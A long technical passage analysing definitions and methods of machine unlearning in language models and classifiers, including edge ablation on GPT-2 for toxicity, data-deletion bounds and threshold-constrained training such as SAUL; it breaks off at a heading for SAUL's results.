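The specificity condition covers only distributions at a distance of exactly 1 from D. If D gives every possible text some probability, no distribution is that far away, and the condition requires nothing. This can easily happen if a developer defines D as the output of a language model trained on toxic posts, or weights texts by a toxicity score that is never quite zero. A model that gives every token the same probability would then count as a perfect removal. Excluding texts with low scores from D restores the condition.

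Theoretical papers on unlearning make opposite assumptions about whether the data to forget and the data to keep overlap. *Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026) assumes that they come from separate regions, which it describes as natural for toxic content. Mohanty, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, also study toxic language, but they assume that neither distribution is more than a fixed number of times as likely as the other to produce any given text. Under that assumption, the distance between the distributions is always below 1, and Li and colleagues' condition would provide no protection.

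The training data is usually a case of partial overlap. Li and colleagues point out that a model may have learned an unwanted behaviour precisely because the training data contains examples of it. Loss on the training distribution as a whole is then allowed to rise, and some rise is unavoidable. If a share w of D′ comes from D and the edit preserves the rest, the formula for mixtures gives

L(M\*, D′) − L(M, D′) = w [L(M\*, D) − L(M, D)].

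One of the fine-tuned models that Li and colleagues used for comparison had a loss of 11.82 nats on toxic text, up from 4.95. On web text that is 1% toxic, this increase alone would raise the average loss by 0.01 × 6.87 = 0.069 nats. If the measured rise were 0.10 nats, about two thirds of it would come from the removal itself and the remaining 0.03 from damage on non-toxic text.

Two distributions can also be too close for any model to lose one and keep the other. Suppose no loss exceeds B, for instance because the evaluator clips it. D and D′ share a probability of 1 − δ, and this shared part contributes equally to both averages. The rest has a share of δ in each, where the losses can differ by at most B. Hence

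|L(M, D) − L(M, D′)| ≤ Bδ,

and a model with a loss above K on D and below K′ on D′ can exist only if the distance is more than (K − K′)/B. With B = 10, K = 5 and K′ = 1, it has to be more than 0.4. If dangerous chemistry questions and ordinary coursework had more than 60% of their probability in common, no editing method could push the loss above 5 nats on the first while keeping it below 1 on the second.

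A large distance doesn't guarantee that the edit is feasible. Copying rare words and copying common words are disjoint, yet the larger models in the earlier copying experiment appeared to use one mechanism for both.

Without a cap on the loss, the bound no longer holds, because an edit can push the average loss on D above K by greatly raising the loss on a tiny part of D. With K = 5, a loss of 500 nats on 1% of D is enough, even if D′ covers the other 99% and the loss there stays at 0.5.

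### Removing a distribution from the training data

Allouah and colleagues apply similar conditions to training data instead of a model. Let D be the unwanted distribution, R the one to preserve and P the distribution of the data after editing. For chosen values of α and ε, they require

KL(D ‖ P) ≥ α and KL(R ‖ P) ≤ ε,

where KL(D ‖ P) is the divergence of P from D. The first condition is removal and the second preservation. They name a single distribution to preserve where Li and colleagues protect every disjoint behaviour, they let it overlap with D, and they tolerate some harm to it.

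If a model reproduces the edited data's probabilities exactly, these thresholds can be restated as losses. The model's loss on D is the entropy floor plus KL(D ‖ P), so requiring a divergence of at least α is the same as setting K to the floor plus α. Its loss on R is at most ε above the floor for R.

Most predictors only learn to give a label for an input, and then the guarantee is weaker. Allouah and colleagues prove that if a predictor h has the lowest possible loss on the edited data, then

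L(h, D) − L(h_D, D) ≥ α − δ₁ and L(h, R) − L(h_R, R) ≤ ε − δ₂,

where h_D and h_R are the best possible predictors for D and R. The correction δ₁ is the divergence between the inputs alone in D and in P, and δ₂ is the same for R. The proof splits the divergence between two distributions of pairs into a part that comes from the inputs and a part that comes from the labels given the inputs. Only the second part affects a predictor's loss.

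The correction helps with preservation, but it can cancel the guarantee of removal entirely. In one of their experiments, the researchers trained a classifier to label online comments as toxic or not. D is the set of comments that contain any of five common profanities, and R is all the other comments. Deleting four fifths of the profane comments makes them rarer but doesn't change the labels of those that remain. Since R contains no profane comments, an ideal predictor trained on the remaining data labels profane comments as before. The whole divergence is in the inputs, so the guaranteed rise in loss is zero. Consistent with this, the classifier's detection rate on profane comments stayed near 88% until the researchers had deleted about 80% of them.

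A language model that predicts whole texts from the first token has no separate inputs, so the correction is zero for an ideal model of this kind. The guaranteed rise in loss can still be tiny. The profane comments made up 8.6% of the training data, and deleting 80% of them at random reduces their share to 1.8%. The loss on a whole profane comment then rises by ln(8.6/1.8), or about 1.5 nats, which is 0.015 nats per token for a comment of 100 tokens.

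For normal distributions with the same variance, Allouah and colleagues derive exactly how much removal is possible before preservation gets worse. If D, R and P all have a variance of 1, the divergence between any two of them is half the squared difference of their means. For example, if D has a mean of 0 and R has a mean of 2, the divergence between them is 2.

| Mean of the edited data P | Removal, KL(D ‖ P) | Cost, KL(R ‖ P) |
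|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 |

The first row is what a normal distribution fitted to equal amounts of both kinds of data would look like before any deletion. Moving the mean to 2 makes P identical to R, which gives a removal of 2 at no cost. Beyond that point, every further step away from D is also a step away from R. The lowest possible cost of a removal α above KL(D ‖ R) is

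ε = (√α − √KL(D ‖ R))²,

which for α = 4.5 gives (2.12 − 1.41)² = 0.5.

Removing the behaviour starts to raise the loss on other data at exactly the point where P equals R, the data on which an oracle model would train. Developers who want a higher loss on D than the oracle's should therefore expect a higher loss on other data too, at least in this simple case. Deleting all the unwanted examples isn't enough, because the model would then train on R, just as the oracle does.

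For deletions short of that, the choice of examples matters. Allouah and colleagues delete the unwanted examples that lie furthest from the average of the wanted ones, since these pull the fitted distribution away from R the most. The table shows the share of unwanted examples they had to delete to halve a measure of the unwanted distribution's influence. The measure was a divergence for the normal distributions, and accuracy or the detection rate on unwanted examples for the real data. On real data they tried several scores for choosing examples and report the best.

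| | Random deletion | Selective deletion | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distributions, close together | 65% | 18% | 72% |
| Normal distributions, far apart | 65% | 50% | 23% |
| Profane comments | 100% | 85% | 15% |
| Spam messages | 90% | 75% | 17% |
| Pictures of cats | 80% | 50% | 38% |

The largest saving comes from artificial data. On profane comments, random deletion reached the target only by deleting everything, so the 15% saving is relative to full deletion. The conference version of the paper, *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, uses that baseline throughout and reports savings of 15–82%. The 82% figure corresponds to the 18% in the first row and doesn't indicate a better method.

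Mohanty and colleagues drop the assumption of normal distributions, which fits the internal signals of language models poorly. They train a classifier to tell the signals for unwanted texts from those for wanted ones. An ideal classifier's log-odds equal ln(D(x)/R(x)) plus a constant, so its scores rank texts by how much more typical they are of D than of R. The researchers prove that for a fixed number of deletions, removing the unwanted texts with the highest D(x)/R(x) gives both the greatest removal and the least harm to R, so the two aims can conflict only over how many texts to delete.

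In one test on newsgroup posts, they measured the gap in perplexity on the unwanted topics between a model trained on all the posts and a model trained only on the wanted ones. Closing half of that gap by retraining required deleting 24% of the unwanted posts when they selected posts with their ranking, and 62% when they selected at random. The ranking's advantage shrank when they used the selected posts as the forget set for SalUn, an unlearning method that updates only the weights most relevant to the forget set. SalUn needed 36% of the unwanted posts with their ranking and 40% with random selection.

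This test's preservation standard was very lenient. The researchers checked only that perplexity on the wanted posts stayed within 5.6 times its starting value, which allows the loss to rise by ln 5.6 ≈ 1.7 nats. Under Li and colleagues' definition, a rise that large on a disjoint behaviour would clearly be a failure.

### The cost of removing pre-trained knowledge

Deleting data before training avoids the problem of shared weights, but developers usually have to edit a model that already exists. The proposition in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* shows how shared weights could make damage unavoidable. Forgetting succeeds when the loss on the target reaches K, so that loss must rise by γ = K − L(M, D).

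The proposition allows knowledge from fine-tuning to be removed without harm to the model's other behaviour, but only because the paper measures harm relative to the model before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues instead compare the edited model with the one the developer set out to edit, so going back to the earlier model fails their specificity condition if fine-tuning also taught the model something useful.

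For knowledge from pre-training there is no earlier copy to go back to, and the proof rests on three assumptions about models close to the original:

- The loss on the target changes by at most c nats per unit of distance that the weights move.
- The original model is nearly optimal on the knowledge to keep, so a small change improves it by at most g nats per unit of distance.
- Moving the weights by a distance r in any direction also carries a penalty of at least μr²/2 on the knowledge to keep.

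By the first assumption, raising the loss by γ requires moving the weights by at least γ/c. By the other two, moving them by r costs at least μr²/2 − gr. If g is small enough, below μγ/(2c), the penalty outweighs any possible improvement at that distance, and the loss on the knowledge to keep must rise by at least

μγ²/(2c²) − gγ/c > 0.

For example, let c = 4, g = 0.05 and μ = 0.8. Raising the loss on the target by 2 nats requires moving the weights by at least 0.5, which raises the loss on the retained data by at least 0.1 − 0.025 = 0.075 nats. If the target loss must rise by 4 nats, that minimum becomes 0.35 nats, nearly five times as much. If the assumptions hold, a stricter K therefore increases the minimum loss on the retained data disproportionately.

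The proposition depends mostly on its third assumption, which the paper itself calls strong. The assumption states mathematically that the target is entangled with everything else, which is close to the proposition's conclusion. It also can't hold for every change to the weights if the model is already at its best on the knowledge to keep. Where a network multiplies by two matrices in succession, slightly enlarging the first and shrinking the second to match alters the weights but leaves every output the same, so the loss doesn't rise. Such changes don't help with forgetting either, and a version of the assumption restricted to changes that affect the output might still hold. Even then, the result would cover only models near the original. The lookup table shows that the definition of removal does not itself require damaging other knowledge.

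The paper's experiments give some support to the idea of entanglement. The researchers taught two vision-language models about invented people and landmarks, then compared how fast the models forgot these and real ones. They used NPO, which lowers the probability of forget-set answers but pushes less as the loss on those answers rises. Accuracy on the invented concepts dropped sharply in the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the real ones declined much more slowly. The average difference across eight methods was smaller, partly because some methods removed very little knowledge and others wrecked the model. Slow forgetting is only indirect evidence that removal does other damage, since knowledge could be hard to remove without being entangled with anything else.

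The search for good settings provides more direct evidence. On one of the two models, many combinations of method and settings reduced accuracy on the concepts to keep as much as on the concepts to forget. After tuning, the best methods lost far less accuracy on the concepts to keep for the same amount of forgetting, so much of the loss in the untuned runs came from the method rather than the knowledge.

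## The definition tested on toxic text and on handwritten digits

Li and colleagues tested their definition of removal on two networks. They edited GPT-2 Small to make it predict toxic text badly, and a very small classifier of handwritten digits to stop it recognising one digit. The GPT-2 results are from 2023, when the model was already weak by the standards of the time, so they are a poor guide to how the same edits would work on a current model. They are more useful as a test of the definition, because the paper reports both the loss on toxic text and the toxicity of the generated text for six versions of GPT-2.

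### Targeted edge ablation

The editing method, *targeted edge ablation*, searches for a small set of connections inside the network whose removal disables the behaviour. It first represents the network as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads, the MLPs, the input and the output. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, so its graph has 158 nodes.

Each component of a transformer receives the sum of the input and the outputs of all earlier components, so each term in that sum can count as a separate edge. The 158 nodes form 158 × 157 / 2 = 12,403 pairs. Heads in the same layer don't receive each other's output, which rules out 66 pairs in each of the 12 layers and leaves 11,611 edges. Conmy and colleagues' graph of the same model has roughly 32,000 edges because it splits each head's input into three.

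Cutting an edge changes one term in the sum that one component takes as input. If the edge runs from a head in layer 2 to the MLP in layer 7, that MLP receives zero, or the head's mean output, instead of the head's actual output. Every other component still receives the actual output. Cutting an edge is therefore more selective than deleting the whole head, which may serve several purposes.

Nobody could try every subset of 11,611 edges. Li and colleagues therefore give each edge a weight w between 0 and 1, and the component at the end of the edge receives

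w × (real signal) + (1 − w) × (replacement).

All the weights start at 1, which leaves the model as it was. Gradient descent then adjusts them, while GPT-2's own parameters stay fixed, to minimise

L(M_w, D_train) − α L(M_w, D_behaviour) + λR(w),

where M_w is the model with the mask applied, D_train is a sample of ordinary text and D_behaviour is a sample of toxic text. The first term keeps the loss on ordinary text low, and the second rewards high loss on toxic text. With α = 0.2, a rise of one nat on toxic text is worth a rise of 0.2 nats on ordinary text. The third term penalises cuts. Its weight λ grows during training, so the search first finds cuts that work and then restores the ones it can do without. The threshold K does not appear.

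For GPT-2, the paper defines R as the sum of the weights w, which would reward cuts instead of penalising them. This is probably a misprint, since the paper says it aims to cut few edges and the digit experiment uses a function of 1 − w.

After training, the researchers round the mask by cutting every edge whose weight is at or below a chosen value and restoring the others in full. From then on, they run the model with those cuts. Replacing signals with zero led to 12 cuts. Replacing them with their means and lowering α to 0.15 led to 84. Because both settings changed, the difference can't be attributed to the replacement value alone. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define an ablation, including how finely to divide the network and which token positions to alter.

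Most research on circuits looks for edges that are sufficient to produce a behaviour. Li and colleagues look for edges that are necessary, which can be far fewer. The number depends on how components combine their input signals. *CLUE* (2025), a later unlearning method that extracts separate circuits for the forget set and the retain set, sorts edges into AND and OR gates. If a component needs two signals at once (AND), cutting either one stops it, but if either signal is enough (OR), both must be cut.

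### The toxic posts

The toxic text came from a dataset that Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues released with their paper *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020) for research on online abuse. It contains 134.5 million posts from the "Politically Incorrect" board of the forum 4chan, written between June 2016 and November 2019. In January 2020 the researchers ran every post that contained text through Perspective API, a classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. Of those posts, 37% scored above 0.5. Li and colleagues drew excerpts only from posts that scored above 0.9.

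The score of 0.9 that marks the boundary of D is hard to interpret. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that the score corresponds to neither the severity of a comment nor the share of people who would call it toxic. The classifier also read only the first 501 characters of each text. Li and colleagues used excerpts, so a passage from a highly toxic post may itself contain nothing toxic.

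The boundary also moved over time, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without publishing version histories. When other researchers rescored *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version, 49% fewer prompts counted as toxic. Papasavva and colleagues stored their scores with the posts, which protects this D from such changes. But Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. After that, nobody will be able to score new posts, so any sample from D will have to come from posts that already have scores.

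For ordinary text, Li and colleagues used 10,000 samples from OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2.

### The comparison models

Li and colleagues compared the two ablated models with three that they made by changing GPT-2's weights. *Gradient ascent* raises the loss on the toxic sample. *Joint fine-tuning* uses the first two terms of the ablation objective, with α = 0.2, and stops early to avoid overfitting.

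*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced *task arithmetic*. This method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted task, then subtracts the resulting change in weights, multiplied by a scaling factor, from the original model's weights. On GPT-2 Large, this cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9, an increase in loss of 0.03 nats.

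Li and colleagues expected ablation to have an advantage over fine-tuning when toxic examples are scarce. Ordinary training text contains some toxic passages, and the objective rewards low loss on those and high loss on the collected ones. A flexible model could do both by memorising the collected posts. A mask has only 11,611 yes-or-no choices, far fewer than the model has weights, so it is less able to memorise them. The worry is reasonable, but the results don't support it for joint fine-tuning, which also raised the loss on toxic posts outside its training sample by almost 7 nats.

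### Results on GPT-2

The table gives losses in nats. The filtered texts are those on which the original model had a loss below 5. The toxicity of completions is the average score, from 0 to 1, that the classifier Detoxify gave to the models' continuations of toxic prompts.

| | Loss on toxic text | Loss on filtered toxic text | Toxicity of completions | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after a toxic prefix |
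|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.954 | 4.435 | 0.453 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| Gradient ascent | 21.339 | 20.980 | 0.015 | 15.287 | 18.415 |
| Task arithmetic | 5.357 | 4.827 | 0.351 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 11.817 | 13.020 | 0.009 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
| 12 edges cut | 5.027 | 4.486 | 0.328 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges cut | 4.895 | 4.470 | 0.280 | 4.180 | 4.515 |

The ablations were moderately successful at making GPT-2 less offensive. Cutting 12 edges lowered the average toxicity of completions by 28%, and cutting 84 lowered it by 38%, with almost no damage to ordinary text. On the prompts where the original model's completions had scored above 0.9, the average fell from 0.944 to 0.567 with 12 cuts and to 0.441 with 84. These larger falls are less convincing, because selecting prompts by their high scores can inflate them, just as selection can inflate the rise in loss on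 the filtered texts. If the completions involved random sampling, a second sample from the unedited model would probably have averaged below 0.944 too.

GPT-2 probably processes toxicity in more places than the 12 edges. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, studied GPT-2 Medium and three newer models after fine-tuning on pairs of preferred and rejected continuations. On GPT-2 Medium, fine-tuning cut the average Detoxify score from 0.545 to 0.210, while the loss on Wikipedia text rose only from 3.08 to 3.15 nats. The neurons most closely aligned with toxicity accounted for at most 24% of the improvement in any of the four models. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. This makes it less surprising that 12 cuts left most of the toxicity in place. It is also compatible with the ablation result, because an edge carries a component's whole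 output, so cutting it can alter every neuron downstream.

Joint fine-tuning gave a much lower toxicity, 0.009, but many of its completions may be harmless only because they are barely coherent. The completions in the table follow toxic prompts, and after a toxic prefix the model's loss on ordinary text was 7.4 nats, a perplexity of about 1,600 compared with 100 for the original model. Without such a prefix, its loss on ordinary text fell slightly.

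Later unlearning research has found the same kind of damage. *RA²* (2026) tested several edited models on 500 general-knowledge questions alone and on another 500 preceded by a prefix from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Models edited with gradient ascent or with GradDiff, whose objective has the same form as joint fine-tuning, gave degenerate answers in both tests. RMU's damage depended on the prefix. On the plain questions, RMU scored 49.2 for word sequences shared with the original model's answers, and the paper's own method scored 49.0. After the hazardous prefix, RMU scored only 28.0, compared with 43.7 for the paper's method. A test on ordinary inputs alone would not have revealed this difference or the harm from joint fine-tuning.

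Toxicity scores are also unreliable when a model no longer writes language, because the average score can make the model look either harmless or more toxic than the original. In Ilharco and colleagues' experiment, gradient ascent pushed perplexity on Wikipedia text above 10 billion, a loss of more than 23 nats. Detoxify classified none of the resulting outputs as toxic, yet gave them an average score of 0.45, compared with 0.06 for the intact model. In Li and colleagues' experiment, gradient ascent also destroyed the model's ability to write language, but the average score was 0.015.

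### Verdicts at K = 5

Li and colleagues don't say what K is in this experiment. They treat a loss below 5 nats as low when they filter the toxic texts, so 5 is the natural value to try. The last column of the table gives every K for which the edit would count as removal from toxic text as a whole, which is the range between the original model's loss and the edited model's.

| | All toxic text, K = 5 | Filtered toxic text, K = 5 | Values of K that make the edit a removal |
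|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Has the behaviour | Has it | – |
| Gradient ascent | Lacks it | Lacks it | 4.954 to 21.339 |
| Task arithmetic | Lacks it | Has it | 4.954 to 5.357 |
| Joint fine-tuning | Lacks it | Lacks it | 4.954 to 11.817 |
| 12 edges cut | Lacks it | Has it | 4.954 to 5.027 |
| 84 edges cut | Has it | Has it | None |

By this test, the model with 12 edges ablated has lost the behaviour of predicting toxic text, and the model with 84 edges ablated still has it, although the second model writes less toxic text. No other choice of K would make the 84-edge ablation count as removing the behaviour, because it lowered the loss. On the filtered texts, which are closer to the D that Li and colleagues describe, neither ablation removes the behaviour at K = 5.

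The 12-edge edit also succeeds only for values of K within a range of 0.073 nats, and the model's loss is only 0.027 nats above 5. If the losses on single texts have a standard deviation of one nat, it would take about 5,300 independent texts to distinguish that margin from zero with 95% confidence.

In Li and colleagues' results, task arithmetic raised the loss on toxic text by 0.403 nats, over five times as much as the 12-edge ablation did, and it also did better on the filtered texts. The ablation did better on the toxicity of completions and on both measures of damage. These results contradict the paper's claim that the ablation beats task arithmetic on every measure of efficacy and specificity. The paper's definition of efficacy mentions only loss, so by that definition task arithmetic is the more effective edit.

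Gradient ascent and joint fine-tuning both raised the loss on toxic text above 10.8 nats, the loss from uniform guessing. After joint fine-tuning, the typical probability of the next token in a toxic post was about one in 136,000, although the vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens. Like the model that reverses true-or-false answers, the jointly fine-tuned model must still detect something about its target. The filtered texts support this, because they were the easiest toxic texts for the original model to predict but became harder than average after joint fine-tuning. The edit therefore had the largest effect where the model's predictions had been best.

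None of the five edits meets both the efficacy condition and the strict form of specificity, which forbids any rise in loss on disjoint behaviours. The 12-edge edit raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.016 nats. Toxic passages within that text could account for the rise only if they made up about 22% of it. The 84-edge edit lowered the loss on both kinds of ordinary text but fails on efficacy. Joint fine-tuning passes the specificity test on plain ordinary text but fails it on ordinary text that follows a toxic prefix. If the loss on other text only has to stay below 5 nats, the 12-edge edit and task arithmetic count as successful on the full set of toxic texts.

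### Why the loss and the writing disagree

For the three milder edits, ranking by loss gives exactly the reverse of ranking by what the models write. Task arithmetic has the highest loss on toxic text and the most toxic completions, while the 84-edge ablation has the lowest loss and the least toxic completions. This is partly because a change too small to notice in an average loss can greatly affect how often a model writes a passage.

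As in the earlier example of a 12-token answer, the probability of writing a whole passage of n tokens with average loss L is

p = e^(−nL).

Suppose a toxic passage has 20 tokens, and an edit lowers the probability of the first from 0.1 to 0.001 but leaves the other 19 unchanged. The total loss rises by ln 100 = 4.61 nats, so the average rises by only 0.23 nats per token, even though the model now writes this passage a hundred times less often. The average changes so little because the model is still given the real first token when it predicts the rest.

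Longer passages make the effect stronger. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* to estimate how often a model would reproduce 50 tokens of a book word for word. If every token has a probability of 90%, the average loss is only 0.11 nats, but the whole passage appears 0.5% of the time. Raising the average loss by another 0.14 nats would make the passage a thousand times rarer.

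By this formula, the 12-edge model's rise of 0.073 nats makes a typical 20-token toxic passage about 4.3 times less likely, which could help explain why its completions became less toxic. But the 84-edge model's fall of 0.059 nats makes such passages about 3.3 times more likely, so passage length can't be the whole explanation.

The other part is that most tokens in a toxic post aren't toxic. Suppose a 20-token post contains one slur. An edit halves the probability of the slur, which adds 0.69 nats to its loss, and lowers the loss on each of the other 19 tokens by 0.10 nats. The average loss on the post falls by (19 × 0.10 − 0.69) / 20 = 0.06 nats, even though the model is half as likely to write the slur. These figures are invented, but they are close to the measured ones. The 84-edge model's loss fell by 0.10 nats on ordinary text after a toxic prefix and by 0.06 nats on toxic text. An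 edit that improves prediction in general but suppresses insults would produce this pattern, though we can't tell from the averages whether that happened.

A different loss function would reverse the result in this example. If the slur counted ten times as much as any other token, the weighted average would rise by (6.9 − 1.9) / 29 = 0.17 nats. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) introduces weights of this kind into unlearning, so that training concentrates on the informative tokens. The definition permits such a loss, but someone must then decide which tokens express the behaviour.

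Loss can also rise without a comparable improvement in what the model writes. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) notes that when training lowers the probability of a target token, that probability may move to a close synonym. A similar shift may explain why task arithmetic raised the loss more than either ablation did but reduced toxicity less. To prevent this shift, the paper evens out the scores of the leading candidate tokens so that no single replacement becomes dominant.

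### Handwritten digits

The second experiment used a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The graph was as fine as possible, with a node for every pixel and neuron and an edge for each of the about 38,000 weights. The aim was to use only 30 examples of one digit, such as 3, to stop the network recognising it.

Li and colleagues grouped the digits into arbitrary pairs and gave each pair one label, so the network had five output neurons. With ten output neurons, the search could simply have cut the 50 edges from the hidden neurons to the output neuron for 3, and the network would never have classified an image as 3 again. Pairing meant that this neuron also had to respond to the digit paired with 3, so the search had to disable the connections that identified 3 and keep those that identified its partner.

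The objective was the same as for GPT-2, with α = 0.3 and a penalty equal to the sum of √(1 − w) over all edges. Because of the square root, cutting one edge completely adds 1 to the penalty, whereas cutting two edges halfway adds 2 × √0.5 ≈ 1.41. The penalty therefore favours weights close to 0 or 1, so that rounding them changes the network less.

The search cut about 400 edges, roughly 1% of the total. Accuracy on 3s that the search had not seen fell from nearly perfect to 21%, close to the 20% expected from random guessing among five labels. Accuracy on the other digits fell from 99% to 97%.

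If the loss is the error rate, the loss on 3s rose from almost zero to 79%. The edit counts as removal for nearly any threshold K between those values, so K doesn't need to be exact. The edit also generalised well from 30 examples. It was less specific than the accuracies suggest, because the error rate on other digits tripled from 1% to 3%. That breaks the strict condition but would satisfy a requirement to keep the error rate below, for example, 10%.

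A network with accuracy near chance might be guessing at random, or it might be confidently giving most 3s the same wrong label. Cross-entropy would distinguish the two cases, because it is ln 5 = 1.61 nats for uniform guessing and much higher for confident mistakes.

### Judging the definition apart from the method

The pairing of labels made the digit experiment a better test of the method, but the definition doesn't require it. With ten separate outputs, cutting the 50 edges to the neuron for 3 would have raised the loss on 3s without making the network worse at other digits. By the definition, that crude edit would have been a better removal than the one Li and colleagues found. Loss measures whether the network still performs the task, so testing how well a search finds the relevant internal connections requires a further condition.

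The definition gives a clear result for the digits because the network's only output is a label and the data cover every form of the behaviour that matters. A network that misclassifies unseen 3s has, for practical purposes, stopped recognising them. With toxic text, the researchers wanted GPT-2 to stop writing insults, but D consisted of forum posts written by people. GPT-2 was never especially good at predicting those posts, with a loss just below 5 nats, 0.69 nats higher than on ordinary web text. Yet it wrote plenty of toxic text when given toxic prompts.

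The ability to predict toxic text may even help a developer who wants clean output. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a one-billion-parameter language model on clean web text and varying amounts of the same 4chan data. With 10% 4chan data, the model's completions of prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* had an average toxicity of 46 out of 100, compared with 31 for a model trained only on clean text. The researchers then steered both models by shifting the signals of 30 attention heads away from toxicity. Under weak steering, the model trained on 4chan data scored 20 and the clean-text model scored 25, with nearly equal losses on ordinary text. Under strong steering, they scored 7 and 13, but the model trained on 4chan data had a higher loss on ordinary text, 3.23 nats compared with 2.88.

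Before steering, the model trained on 4chan almost certainly had the lower loss on 4chan posts, so by the loss-based definition it had more of the unwanted behaviour. The researchers say its toxicity was easier to suppress because it had also formed a clearer internal representation of toxicity. A developer who removed the model's ability to predict such posts before steering it might therefore make its writing harder to control.

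The definition would come closer to what Li and colleagues wanted if D consisted of toxic prompts paired with the toxic completions that the original model writes. A higher loss on those pairs would mean that the edited model had become less likely to repeat those completions. But any such D fixes the completions in advance, and an edited model may write insults that the original never produced. To find those, someone has to sample from the edited model and judge what it writes.

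## Using the threshold as a training constraint

Li and colleagues' definition of removal depends on the threshold K, but K played no part in how they trained their edits. Apart from a penalty on cuts, they minimised an objective of the form

L(M, R) − λ L(M, F),

where R is the retain set, F is the forget set and λ is a fixed weight. GradDiff and many other unlearning methods minimise the same kind of expression. Since 2025, several groups have instead written a threshold into the training itself, either as a minimum for the forget loss or as a maximum for the retain loss.

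### What a weight leaves open

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so raising the forget loss always improves the weighted objective. Raising it from 20 to 30 nats improves the objective as much as raising it from 0 to 10, although at 20 nats the model already gives the right token a probability of about two in a billion. In *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025) argue that maximising cross-entropy therefore makes training unstable and gives little guidance on when a model has forgotten enough.

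The weight λ affects how far forgetting goes, but the effect is hard to predict. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) analyses a simple case in which both losses are parabolas along a line in the network's parameter space. Suppose the original model is at w = 0, and moving to w raises the retain loss by w²/2 and makes the forget loss (w − 1)²/2. The retain loss is then lowest at w = 0 and the forget loss at w = 1. For λ below 1, the weighted objective has its minimum at w = −λ/(1 − λ).

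| Weight λ | Forget loss | Rise in retain loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.684 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 12.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.9 | 50.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 or more | No minimum | No minimum |

A developer who wants a forget loss of 5 nats needs a weight of 0.684. With a real network, the developer would have to find this weight by trial and error. If the retain loss rose twice as steeply, the same forget loss would need a weight of 1.37. A small increase in the weight does severe damage when it is already close to the largest usable value.

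Training the model towards uniform predictions on the forget set avoids endless forgetting. A language model calculates a score for every token and then converts the scores into probabilities. At each position in the forget set, Entesari and colleagues square the gap between the highest score and the average score, and train the model to make the result small. The squared gap reaches zero when all the scores are equal, which makes the probabilities uniform, and it can't fall any further.

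A small gap also guarantees a high loss. With V tokens and a gap of at most δ, no token can have a probability above

1 / (1 + (V − 1) e^(−Vδ/(V − 1))).

For 50,000 tokens and a gap of 2, this limit is 0.015%, so the loss is at least 8.8 nats for any label. The stopping point may still be further than a developer needs to go, because a model retrained without the forget set usually does better than uniform guessing on that set.

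### A minimum forget loss

With a threshold, the problem becomes

minimise L(M, R) subject to L(M, F) ≥ K.

The constraint is Li and colleagues' efficacy condition, measured on a sample. Their specificity condition becomes a goal, which is to minimise retain loss as far as the constraint allows. The resulting loss may still be well above the original model's, and it is only an average over R.

Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, apply this form to language models. They start from the Lagrangian,

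L(M, R) + λ (K − L(M, F)),

where λ is now called the multiplier and can't be negative. For any fixed λ, this differs from the weighted objective only by the constant λK. The difference is that SAUL adjusts λ during training, using the rule

new λ = max(0, λ + μ (K − L(M, F))),

where μ is a step size.

Suppose K = 5, μ = 0.1 and the multiplier is 0.2. If the forget loss is 3 nats, it is 2 nats below the threshold, and the multiplier rises to 0.2 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4. If training then raises the forget loss to 6 nats, the multiplier falls to 0.4 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.3. The multiplier is still above zero, so SAUL takes another step that raises the forget loss, even though the loss is past the threshold. If the loss stayed at 6, the multiplier would reach zero after three more updates. SAUL would then skip the forgetting step and train only on the retain set. Forgetting would resume if that training lowered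 the forget loss far enough below 5.

The delay before forgetting stops can be long. In one of Choi and colleagues' tests, the multiplier started at 1 and μ was 0.0003. Even if the forget loss were 10 units above the threshold, the multiplier would take more than 300 updates to reach zero.

Whether the multiplier λ is zero probably matters more than its exact size. SAUL multiplies the forgetting gradient by λ and passes the result to the AdamW optimiser, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. A constant nonzero factor cancels out in this division.

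SAUL also measures the forget loss, and applies the constraint, after moving the model's current parameters a short distance in the direction that lowers that loss fastest. The forget loss therefore has to stay high under small changes to the parameters, though Choi and colleagues warn that attempts to recover the knowledge may still succeed.

*Certifying the Right to be Forgotten* (Jiang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) had used the same constrained form eight months earlier, for classifiers that several organisations train together while each keeps its own data. Its measure of forgetting is the entropy of the predictions minus their KL divergence from uniform. With C classes this equals twice the entropy, minus ln C, so it can't exceed ln C, and for ten classes no model can meet a threshold above 2.30. The paper's algorithm departs from its theory by comparing the threshold with the gradient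 of this measure, instead of its value, when updating the multiplier. The multiplier therefore doesn't track how far the model is from the threshold.

### SAUL's results

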